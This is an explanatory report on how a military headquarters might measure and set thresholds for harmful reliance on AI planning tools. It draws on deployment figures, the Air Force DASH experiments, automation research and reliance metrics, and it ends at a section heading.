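# Indicators and thresholds for judging when AI use in military planning has gone too far

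## How military planning works and where AI tools enter it

In military planning, a headquarters turns a mission from a higher command into orders for its own units. A commander directs the planning, and the staff, the officers who analyse, plan and write orders, do most of the work. Since the 1970s, staffs have used decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems that relied on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data, and many include a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can summarise reports and draft text.

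In 2025 and 2026 the United States and NATO gave AI tools to a very large number of people. A defence organisation's ability to tell when that use has gone too far, and to set the limit in advance, depends a good deal on which part of the planning the software does. An officer who lets a program format an order gives up much less control than one who lets it choose the plan.

### One brigade order, step by step

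A fictional US Army brigade of about 4,000 soldiers receives an order from its division at 06:00 to seize a bridge by 18:00 the next day, so that another brigade can cross the river. Its staff plans the attack using the military decision-making process, the Army's seven-step planning method. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduces an Army handbook on the method and stresses that it works only with an involved commander and a practised staff. The Army wrote the handbook because units at its training centres were doing the process badly. Any comparison of planning with and without AI therefore has to start from how real staffs plan, including the steps they skip and the mistakes they make.

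Planning begins with receipt of mission, when the commander decides how to divide the time. By an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters keeps a third for its own planning and leaves two thirds to its subordinates, which gives the brigade 12 of its 36 hours. Meanwhile, the staff collects maps, reads the division's order and its annexes, and updates its figures for fuel, ammunition and troop strength. Software now does much of the collecting. The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one of the system's language-model tools, Maven Threads,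 which lets officers upload documents and run analyses on them. A staff with such a tool can have a summary of the division's order within minutes.

In mission analysis, the next step, the staff lists the tasks that the division has stated and those it has only implied. For instance, if the brigade must hold the bridge for a day, somebody has to bring air defence forward, although the order never mentions it. Intelligence officers work out the enemy's most likely and most dangerous actions. The staff also separates facts from assumptions. The commander then approves a mission statement and issues an intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and how things should stand at the end. Language models can propose task lists and assumptions at this stage. Other AI models search the incoming intelligence. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS describes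 how computer vision marks possible targets in satellite and drone imagery for people to check.

In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission, each detailed enough to compare with the others. The brigade's planners produce three: an attack along the main road, an approach by forest tracks to the north, and a helicopter landing on the far bank. Under Army doctrine, each must be feasible with the troops and time available, acceptable in its risks, suitable to the mission, complete, and distinguishable from the rest, so that the commander has a real choice. The commander may already have ruled some ideas in or out. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop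 possible courses of action. Palantir had demonstrated this in 2023, though only with an illustrative scenario, in which an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action.

The staff then analyses each course of action, usually by war-gaming it. One officer plays the enemy, and the group talks through action, reaction and counteraction, noting where the plan fails. They may find, for example, that on the forest route the artillery falls out of range just as the enemy's reserve arrives. Computers are good at calculating travel times and fuel use because these follow from physics, unlike the enemy's choices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction in its review of military decision-support systems and concludes that no system can remove the uncertainty from a question such as "What will the enemy do?" NATO (2026)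 reports that its version of Maven automated scripting and the opposing force's responses during the 2026 exercise Steadfast Deterrence. War-gaming a real plan in a brigade under time pressure is harder than managing an exercise. Stanley has said that the Pentagon is working to bring modelling and simulation into Maven.

Comparing the courses of action is the most arithmetical step. The staff scores each against criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so that a course's total is the sum of weight times score. With invented scores, where 3 is best, the brigade's matrix could look like this:

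| Criterion | Main road | Forest tracks | Helicopter landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Low losses | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Simplicity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total, equal weights | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Total, losses counted twice | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The main road scores best with equal weights, but the forest tracks score best when losses count double. Staffs can make mistakes in weighting even without software. A 2016 change to an older U.S. Army manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), corrected errors in how to weight the criteria. Decision-support systems can also generate and rank courses of action, as Wood and colleagues note. The most concrete public description of ranking in Maven comes from targeting, where the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a strike, and users compare them by time, distance and fuel. Palantir also lists "AI-enabled deliberate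 planning and execution" among Maven's capabilities, but the public material describes it in much less detail. In the brigade's case, a tool that suggested the weights would in effect have picked the route, and the commander would see a tidy table with that route ranked first.

The commander approves the plan and can accept the staff's recommendation, change it, combine two courses of action or tell the staff to do more work. None of the tools described here makes that decision. But the commander chooses among options that other people, and now software, have found, filtered and scored over the previous ten hours. A rule that a human must approve the plan does not regulate any of that earlier work.

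Finally, the staff writes the order in five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, command and signal), with annexes for areas such as fires, engineers and medical support. The commander signs it, and the battalion commanders explain their parts back to show they understand them. Drafting is an obvious use for a language model, and Wood and colleagues mention briefings and reports among the products that vendors advertise. But a small drafting mistake, such as a wrong time for the artillery to stop firing, can kill people.

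### How many people use these tools

The largest deployment by headcount is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. The War Department (2025), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Two months later it had passed one million unique users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June 2026 the War Department (2026) reported over 1.6 million unique users and hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. On 22 September James Mazol, a senior official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. He said the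 department had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration.

Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. This conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, since a platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had. Mazol's count was probably old, because Fortune (2026) had reported the same figure on 1 September. The two officials may also have counted different things.

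Neither number measures planning. People use the portal for back-office work and much else, and Mazol spoke of extending frontier models beyond the controlled unclassified network to the secret and top-secret ones, where a brigade's attack plan would normally be kept. The GenAI.mil task force's work is more closely linked to planning staffs. It is streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

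Maven has fewer users, but they work closer to operations. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function, use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS inferred about 80,000 users a year later (20,000 × 2²) from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In September 2026, Harper reported that a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000. The Army is adding Maven to its schools, with an eight-hour course for operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, 2026). Most public evidence on Maven's performance concerns targeting, including the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck with its help on the first day of the war in Iran. There is some doubt about its wider role in command. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon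 appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cited sources who questioned its early impact.

NATO bought its own version specifically for planning. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (April 2025) reported that Allied Command Operations, the alliance's operational headquarters, would start using it within 30 days. The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, and the alliance's accreditation board has cleared it for the classified network. It can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO task force behind it, said it had more than 10,000 users in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Military Strategy Magazine's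 *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway.

NATO headquarters draw their officers from many member states, so planners from many countries besides the United States now use the same software. Less information is available about national forces. Stanley said the Pentagon was working with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with "a few" NATO and Asian allies, to help them avoid mistakes it had already made. He gave no user counts for these countries.

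User counts can also be high where staff work has changed little. In the same month as the GenAI.mil announcements, Canter (2026), who has served as a Pentagon staff officer, wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that typical staff officers there still did essentially what their predecessors did in 1956: charts, papers, briefings and coordination between offices. A person who opened the portal once to shorten an email and a person who drafts every operations order with it both count as one user. A headquarters can't judge reliance without knowing what people do with the tool inside the planning process.

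### The Marine Corps college trial

In a trial during its 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on surveys of the students and on usage rates that the vendor could observe.

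Students used the model most early in the process, especially in mission analysis, and less in the later steps. Chapa and Cantu's explanation is that mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, the search for new ideas, whereas later steps narrow those ideas down. They also found that students turned to the model mainly outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant. Students also frequently asked each other instead.

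Students who kept using the model in the later steps rated its answers more highly. Continued use may have led to better answers, or the students who already liked the answers may have been the ones who kept using it. Chapa and Cantu suggest that the group was self-selecting. The evidence is also limited because there were few users and the students rated quality themselves, with no independent grading of plans made with and without the model. The college followed the joint planning process, which is similar but not identical to the Army's. The models on GenAI.mil today are also considerably stronger than anything available in 2024, so a staff in late 2026 may not show the same fall in use after mission analysis.

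The unevenness of use does carry over. A single figure for "AI use" in that college would have averaged heavy use in one step with light use in others, and combined novices asking for basic facts with experts checking their own work. An officer who relies on the model outside his specialty gains the most from it but is also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Chapa and Cantu saw too little use as the problem, and recommend that planning teams compare their work with the model's output at set checkpoints.

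### The terms of the question

Planners can rely on AI tools too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Suppose the brigade's software lists the bridge as strong enough for tanks, but an engineer report from that morning shows that it is not. The staff shows automation bias if it routes the tanks over the bridge anyway, or if it never looks for the report because the software raised no warning. CSET warns that language models can make this worse because they may present false information confidently and make up justifications for it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. If the software correctly reports that rain has flooded the forest tracks, but the planners ignore the report because the software was wrong last week, the attacking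 force gets stuck in the mud.

To catch either error, a headquarters has to track indicators, which are things it measures repeatedly because it expects their values to change as reliance becomes harmful. A simple example is the share of AI-drafted paragraphs that officers alter before an order goes out. A threshold is the value of an indicator at which the organisation has agreed to act. The brigade could decide that a second officer must check every draft if the share of altered paragraphs drops below 10 per cent. But a fall from 40 per cent to 5 could mean either that the software has improved or that officers have stopped reading the drafts.

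A task limit, by contrast, reserves a given task for people whatever the indicators show. For example, it might require the commander to write the intent without a machine draft. CSET's advice that commanders should set the time, place and context in which a system may be used is similar but less strict. Task limits can be set without measurement, but somebody has to choose the tasks, and limiting the wrong one loses the software's help without any benefit.

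Canter expects too much automation to erode a workforce's critical thinking and too little to leave its processes outdated, and he argues that agencies should ask where to automate rather than whether. The fictional brigade's commander could accept all of that and still not know, after twelve months with the software, whether the staff's use of it had become harmful. To find out, the headquarters would have to decide what to measure and at what value to act, preferably before it came to depend on the software.

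## When more reliance on AI makes decisions worse

The fictional brigade needs to know which harm it wants to detect before it can choose what to measure. People who warn that a staff relies too much on AI may mean that its decisions are getting worse, that it could not cope if the tool failed, that it considers fewer ideas, or that nobody can answer for what it decides. A headquarters can have any one of these problems without the others.

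### Four meanings of "too much"

Worse decisions are the most direct harm. Suppose the brigade's software recommends the forest tracks, the staff accepts without asking the engineers, who would have ruled out the route, and the attack bogs down. The staff would have chosen better with less reliance on the software. To show this for more than a single case, somebody has to compare the staff's decisions on similar problems at two levels of reliance, using an agreed standard for a good plan.

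A staff's inability to plan without its software stays hidden as long as the software works. A brigade might plan well with it for a year, then lose its connection to enemy jamming the night before an attack and find that nobody can work out a road movement table by hand. Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force raised this problem at an Army conference on AI in 2019. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* quotes him on the need for units to operate when "disconnected from the hive", which he wanted them to practise more than once a year.

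Kumashiro also warned against losing "the creativity of the human mind". A staff that takes all its courses of action from one language model may receive three workable plans that cross the river at the same place. All three could pass every quality check, but the commander would have no real choice about where to cross, and an enemy who had noticed the pattern could wait there.

The remaining harm is to accountability, because a commander can be legally responsible for a decision without being able to explain it. James McPherson, a senior Army civilian, told the same conference that US commanders would "always retain full responsibility for the weapons they employ". But if software set the weights in the brigade's comparison matrix, and no officer knows why losses counted double, an inquiry into a failed attack will find who approved the plan but not the reasons for choosing it.

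More reliance on AI can reduce one of these harms while increasing another. If a brigade lets software plan every routine convoy, its convoys may improve while its officers, who no longer practise, become less able to plan one unaided. Its use of AI would then be excessive in one sense but not in the other, and the commander would have to decide which matters more.

The share of the work that AI does, such as the proportion of an order's paragraphs that software drafted, measures none of the four harms. Software could draft 90 per cent of the brigade's order, mostly unit lists and radio frequencies, while officers choose the plan, check the grid references and can defend every choice. Or it could do 1 per cent of the work and still pick the route, by setting the matrix weights. The share also doesn't show whether the advice was right or what the staff could do without the software.

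General Robert Brown, who had recently retired as commander of US Army Pacific, said at the 2019 conference that when a commander is confident in the data, analytics might be 75 per cent of a decision and "the art" 25. In another case, he said, it might be "just the opposite". Brown was describing judgement and did not propose a limit. A 75 per cent cap would ignore his point that the proportion depends on how good the information is.

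### A model of checking

Decision quality is the easiest of the four harms to put into a formula. The model here is an illustration and not a finding about any real staff. It treats every plan as either good or bad and uses four probabilities:

- *a*: the tool's recommendation is right.
- *h*: the staff's own plan is right when it works without the tool. This is its unaided performance.
- *d*: the staff catches the error when the tool's advice is wrong. The remainder, 1 − *d*, is the overreliance rate, the share of cases with wrong advice in which people follow it.
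- *r*: the staff wrongly rejects the advice when it is right.

Whenever the staff rejects the tool's recommendation, rightly or wrongly, it uses its own plan instead. It can then end up with a good plan in three ways. It can accept right advice, with probability *a*(1 − *r*). It can reject right advice but have a good plan of its own, with probability *arh*. Or it can catch wrong advice and have a good plan of its own, with probability (1 − *a*)*dh*. Joint accuracy is the sum:

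*J* = *a*(1 − *r*) + *arh* + (1 − *a*)*dh*

If the staff simply accepted everything, which is full deference, its accuracy would be *a*. Subtracting *a* from *J* gives the net effect of checking:

*J* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*dh* − *ar*(1 − *h*)

Checking the AI's advice produces more good plans than full deference only if the staff replaces wrong advice with a good plan more often than it replaces right advice with a bad one, that is, only if (1 − *a*)*dh* exceeds *ar*(1 − *h*).

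The table assumes a staff that catches half of the tool's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly rejects a tenth of its good advice (*r* = 0.1). It applies these rates to 1,000 planning problems, first with a mediocre tool and a fairly good staff, then with an excellent tool and a weak staff.

| Per 1,000 problems | Tool right 80%, staff 60% | Tool right 97%, staff 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that the staff rejects | 80 | 97 |
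| Good plans lost through those rejections | 32 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations that the staff catches | 100 | 15 |
| Good plans gained through those catches | 60 | 7 |
| Good plans with full deference | 800 | 970 |
| Good plans with checking | 828 | 927 |
| Good plans without the tool | 600 | 480 |

Checking raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.828 with the 80 per cent tool, so a staff that stopped checking would be relying on it too much. With the 97 per cent tool, checking in the same way lowers accuracy from 0.97 to about 0.927. Checking would then improve accuracy only if the staff rejected less than about 1.4 per cent of the tool's correct advice. Even if the staff caught every error, that limit would rise only to about 2.9 per cent, because the staff's replacement plans fail more than half the time.

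The overreliance rate is 50 per cent in both columns, but the brigade loses 60 good plans per 1,000 to missed errors with the weaker tool and only 7 with the stronger one. A headquarters that measured only how often its officers accept wrong advice would miss this difference. For the staff that is right 60 per cent of the time, checking stops helping once the tool's accuracy reaches about 88 per cent, so a software update could turn a useful check into a harmful one.

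Using the tool is a separate matter from checking it. In both columns of the table, working without the tool is the least accurate option, and the staff does far better using it with imperfect checks.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The figures of 97 and 48 per cent come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In this series of experiments, companies and a military team build software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Much of the work is closer to targeting than to a brigade's seven-step planning, but the experiments directly compared human and machine courses of action.

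In DASH-2, a targeting experiment in the summer of 2025, six industry teams and one military team had two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools that choose a weapon system for a target others have already identified. The developers watched crews do the task without machine help and designed their software around what they saw. In the final demonstrations, human-only crews competed with crews using the tools, and the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality.

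The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software answered in under ten seconds with accuracy "on par with human performance", and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three, but the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather.

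The two accounts are compatible if the crews also produced flawed options. If the tool and the staff were equally accurate, there would be a good case for checking, because *h* would equal *a* and the net effect of checking would reduce to *a*(1 − *a*)(*d* − *r*). Checking then helps whenever the staff rejects wrong advice more often than right advice, which is an easy condition to meet. But subtle errors such as the infrared one keep *d* low, since an officer has to know both the sensor and the forecast to notice them. According to the official account, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. After that change, a crew that had just learned how far to trust the tool would have had to learn again.

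DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems were broader and closer to planning. Crews had to plan an airstrike, move aircraft from a damaged base, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal or protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The results come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, which quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and the "best in machine-class solutions" reached "97% viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid.

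Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's fuller report, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, gives the criteria for "viable and tactically valid" or indicates whether the graders knew which options came from software. "Viable" is presumably a minimum standard, roughly what the Army means by feasible. A commander also wants to know which of several workable plans is best.

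The comparison also set the best AI tool against typical people. Picking the best of six tools after seeing the results inflates its score. If six tools each had a true score of 90 per cent and graders marked 20 options from each, the top score would average about 97 per cent through luck alone. The winner in DASH-3 also had an advantage over the human participants, who often forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing material, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. Its developers had reworked that material so that the tool could read all of it.

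Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people outside their normal training and under time pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems spanning several kinds of warfare. Some were junior, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would surely do better than 48 per cent, though DASH-3 gives no way to estimate by how much.

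Weather is another reason for caution, because the simulation could not fully represent it and people had to insert effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude had blamed this sort of factor for the non-viable options in DASH-2. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH-3, but the software faced only a limited version of a problem it had handled badly a few weeks before.

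The 97 and 48 per cent figures compare the best software's options with people's own options, so they don't directly measure how well people do when they use the tool. They could serve as rough values for *a* and *h* in that scenario, but they don't provide *d*, *r* or *J*. With less extreme values, such as a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time and a staff that is right 70 per cent, the same checking habits would raise accuracy slightly, from 0.90 to 0.908. So DASH-3 can't justify telling planners to stop checking.

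Later experiments have concentrated on speed and workload instead. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that after a larger event in May 2026, Ohlund described much faster decisions but said the data analysis was unfinished. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on operators' workload from the next DASH. These measures are useful, but a headquarters can't tell from them whether its checks help.

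An experiment has to plant AI errors to show whether people recover from them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a nonmilitary study in which 100 people solved puzzles, 20 without AI and the rest with one of four kinds of AI support. In each AI condition, six of the AI's predictions were right and four were wrong. The researchers could therefore separate agreement with right predictions, which is 1 − *r*, from recovery after wrong ones, which is roughly *d* times *h*. An air force could run the same kind of test with courses of action.

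### How the assumptions change the answer

In the model, a staff that rejects the tool's plan starts again with its own. Real planners often repair the plan instead. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some of the software's output was "about 80% solutions" and gave the crew a starting point. If a repaired plan is good 90 per cent of the time, checking in the table's second case raises accuracy from 0.97 to about 0.974 instead of lowering it. Checking breaks even when about 87 per cent of repairs succeed. So the harm from checking a very good tool comes mostly from what the staff does after it objects, and a brigade could reduce that harm by having officers fix the specific fault they found.

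It also assumes that the tool and the staff make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, because some problems are hard for both. Suppose the staff in the first case is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 20 per cent on problems the 80 per cent tool gets wrong and 70 per cent on the others. Joint accuracy falls from 0.828 to 0.796, slightly below the 0.80 that full deference would give. Because the averages for the tool and the staff haven't changed, a headquarters that measured each separately would still have concluded that checking helps.

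Harder problems may also lower *d*. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, an experiment in which people classified shapes, participants sought more help from automation on difficult tasks and were influenced more by it. If officers behave the same way, they will be worst at checking AI output on hard problems, where checking matters most. This is a reason to measure *d* separately for hard problems, but not an estimate of its value, because classifying shapes is very different from planning a river crossing.

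Shared evidence also makes human and AI judgments dependent on each other. Suppose an intelligence officer reads a drone report and concludes that the enemy's reserve is moving north. The software produces the same conclusion from the same report. The officer now feels twice as sure, although both judgments rest on one report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and models its effects mathematically. The model divides the effect of AI advice into the value of the information it adds and a penalty for the way people misuse it. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds that value.

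The key quantity in their model is overlap, the fraction of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For someone who estimates a quantity and ignores the overlap completely, their equations imply a simple condition. Advice does harm if

*τ*ₐ < (2*λ* − 1)*τ*ₛ

where *λ* is the overlap, *τ*ₐ is the precision of the AI's evidence and *τ*ₛ is the precision of what the person knew beforehand (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). With an overlap of 50 per cent or less, the right side is zero or negative, and advice never hurts. With an overlap of 80 per cent, it hurts if the AI's evidence is less than 60 per cent as precise as the person's own knowledge. A tool that summarises documents the officer has already read could easily have that much overlap.

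Amin and colleagues also find that if AI improves but people don't get better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the most accurate decisions at any level of overlap. The second column of the table follows the same pattern. This finding is only about accuracy. A commander who accepted it would still have to explain the decisions, keep an enemy from predicting them, and plan when the network was down.

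Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that all bad plans do equal harm. The formula counts a plan that fails because the software chose the wrong weapon for the weather the same as a plan that arrives an hour late because an officer distrusted good advice. In the second case, checking loses seven times as many good plans as it gains. It would still be worthwhile if each disaster it prevented were more than seven times as harmful as each bad plan it caused. Commanders make such judgements all the time, but a headquarters would have to write the ratio down before it could use this formula to set a threshold. It would also have to account for the time checking takes.

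Finally, the second column of the table probably understates how well the staff decides, and it may overstate how well the tool does, because it counts viable options whether or not they are good or get chosen. A staff that proposes three options, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, has an 86 per cent chance of proposing at least one that is. If its officers can tell which one works, they will choose a viable option much more often than 48 per cent of the time. A tool whose options are 97 per cent viable could still rank a poor one first.

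### From analysing information to choosing an action

In the model, the staff accepts or rejects a single recommendation. Planning software helps in many other ways, which engineers classify by level of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. A common scale has ten levels, from complete human control to a machine that decides and acts alone. At level four, the machine does the analysis and people only decide whether they agree with its recommendation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that even studies at this one level disagreed on whether experts show automation bias. The level alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether officers will follow bad advice.

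A related scheme divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision, and carrying out the action. In the brigade, software that gathers drone reports acquires information, and software that estimates when the enemy's reserve will reach the bridge analyses it. Software that ranks the forest tracks above the main road recommends a decision. Software that sent the order out without a human signature would be carrying out the action, but none of the brigade's planning tools does this. Researchers combine the level and the stage into a "degree of automation", which rises when the machine does more within a stage or works at a later one.

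In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that a higher degree of automation makes people worse at dealing with failure. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others, which combined 18 experiments. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when the machine broke down and people had to do the task by hand (an average of −0.34).

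The 2014 study is best known for its claim that people cope worse with a breakdown when automation has moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The study's explanation is that people who choose an action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, so they can take over when the machine stops. For a planning staff, the point to worry about would then be when software starts to rank courses of action.

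The correlation of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, with correlations of about −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey, who wrote the meta-analysis with Wickens and Li, also co-wrote the papers on both. Because many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, the analysis used ranks, which can show that performance fell but not by how much. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies. The analysis measured how well people take over after a complete breakdown, so it bears on the brigade's inability to cope but does not directly measure whether officers accept a bad ranking from software that appears to be working.

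In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested how the degree of automation affects professionals. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews handled failures no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. They had argued in an earlier exchange with another researcher that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, so experiments on one may be a poor guide to the other.

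Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation was software that guided crews through procedures. A valve in the plant failed while the software kept working, and a good assistant might well help people deal with a stuck valve. The experiment did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, not what those readings currently were. The crews' own ratings, however, did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

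The point about the valve seems to settle the narrower question. If the brigade's software correctly warns that a bridge has collapsed and the staff copes well, that doesn't show how they would cope if the software were wrong. But the point only removes a piece of evidence against the boundary. It isn't evidence that experienced professionals become worse at handling failure when software crosses the boundary, and Wickens and colleagues call the matter open.

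Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control environment and found that people's performance varied least at the highest level of automation. Perceived workload fell as automation rose, even during disruptions. A middle level also brought much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost. These findings are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more automation makes people struggle when conditions get difficult, although a disruption is not the same as a failure of the automation.

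*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students controlled simulated air traffic with software that sometimes failed. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software automatically moved one of the aircraft to a new height. In both groups, it missed 6 of 30 conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft that would come too close. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, but the share they resolved did not differ reliably between the groups.

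Twelve seconds matter far more to two aircraft on converging paths than to a staff with 12 hours to write an order. The more automated version also carried out the action, so the experiment did not test the stage planners care about most, where software recommends and a person chooses. A test closer to the brigade's work would give experienced officers the same intelligence in two forms, one with analysis alone and one that adds ranked courses of action, with the same error in both. The step from analysis to ranking is a sensible place to start measuring, but until someone runs such a test, there is too little evidence to set a limit there.

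## Measuring whether staff accept wrong advice

The brigade can learn how well its officers catch the software's mistakes without waiting for that experiment. In any exercise where somebody knows the right answers, it can measure how often officers follow wrong advice (the overreliance rate, 1 − *d*) and how often they reject right advice (*r*). It needs both rates because a staff that ignored the software would have an overreliance rate of zero.

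### Four rates from one set of cases

Suppose the brigade gives its officers 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain bridge can carry a tank. An officer answers, sees the software's answer, and then gives a final answer. The results below are invented.

| Officer's first answer | Software's answer | Cases | Final answer agrees with software | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
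| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The software was wrong in 40 cases, and officers ended up with its wrong answer in 28 of them, so the overreliance rate is 70 per cent. It was right in 160 cases, and officers rejected its answer in 10, or about 6 per cent.

In 20 of those 28 cases, however, the officer had made the same mistake before seeing the software's answer. The software failed to correct those officers but didn't mislead them. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, a 2023 paper, separates the two situations with a two-part measure. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) counts how often people correctly override wrong suggestions and how often they follow correct ones. Campagner et al. (2026) give the formulas:

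relative AI reliance = positive AI reliance ÷ (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = positive self-reliance ÷ (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

When the officer was wrong at first and the software was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the officer switched to the right answer (positive AI reliance) rather than keeping the wrong one (negative self-reliance). In the table, that is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75 per cent. When the officer was right at first and the software was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the officer kept the right answer (positive self-reliance) rather than switching to the wrong one (negative AI reliance). That is 12 ÷ (12 + 8), or 60 per cent. A perfect staff would score 100 per cent on both.

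Campagner et al. also list a simpler measure, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. Here it is 38 out of 60, or 63 per cent, but this figure combines the 30 officers who corrected a mistake with the 8 who made one by switching.

The relative measures require officers to give an answer before they see the software's advice, but officers use planning software largely to avoid writing their own plan first. An exercise could ask them for a quick judgement before they open the tool, but they may then defend that judgement more stubbornly than usual. The overreliance rate doesn't require a first answer, so it is easier to collect in ordinary staff work, although it counts as overreliance some mistakes that officers would have made without the software.

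### Why the acceptance rate misleads

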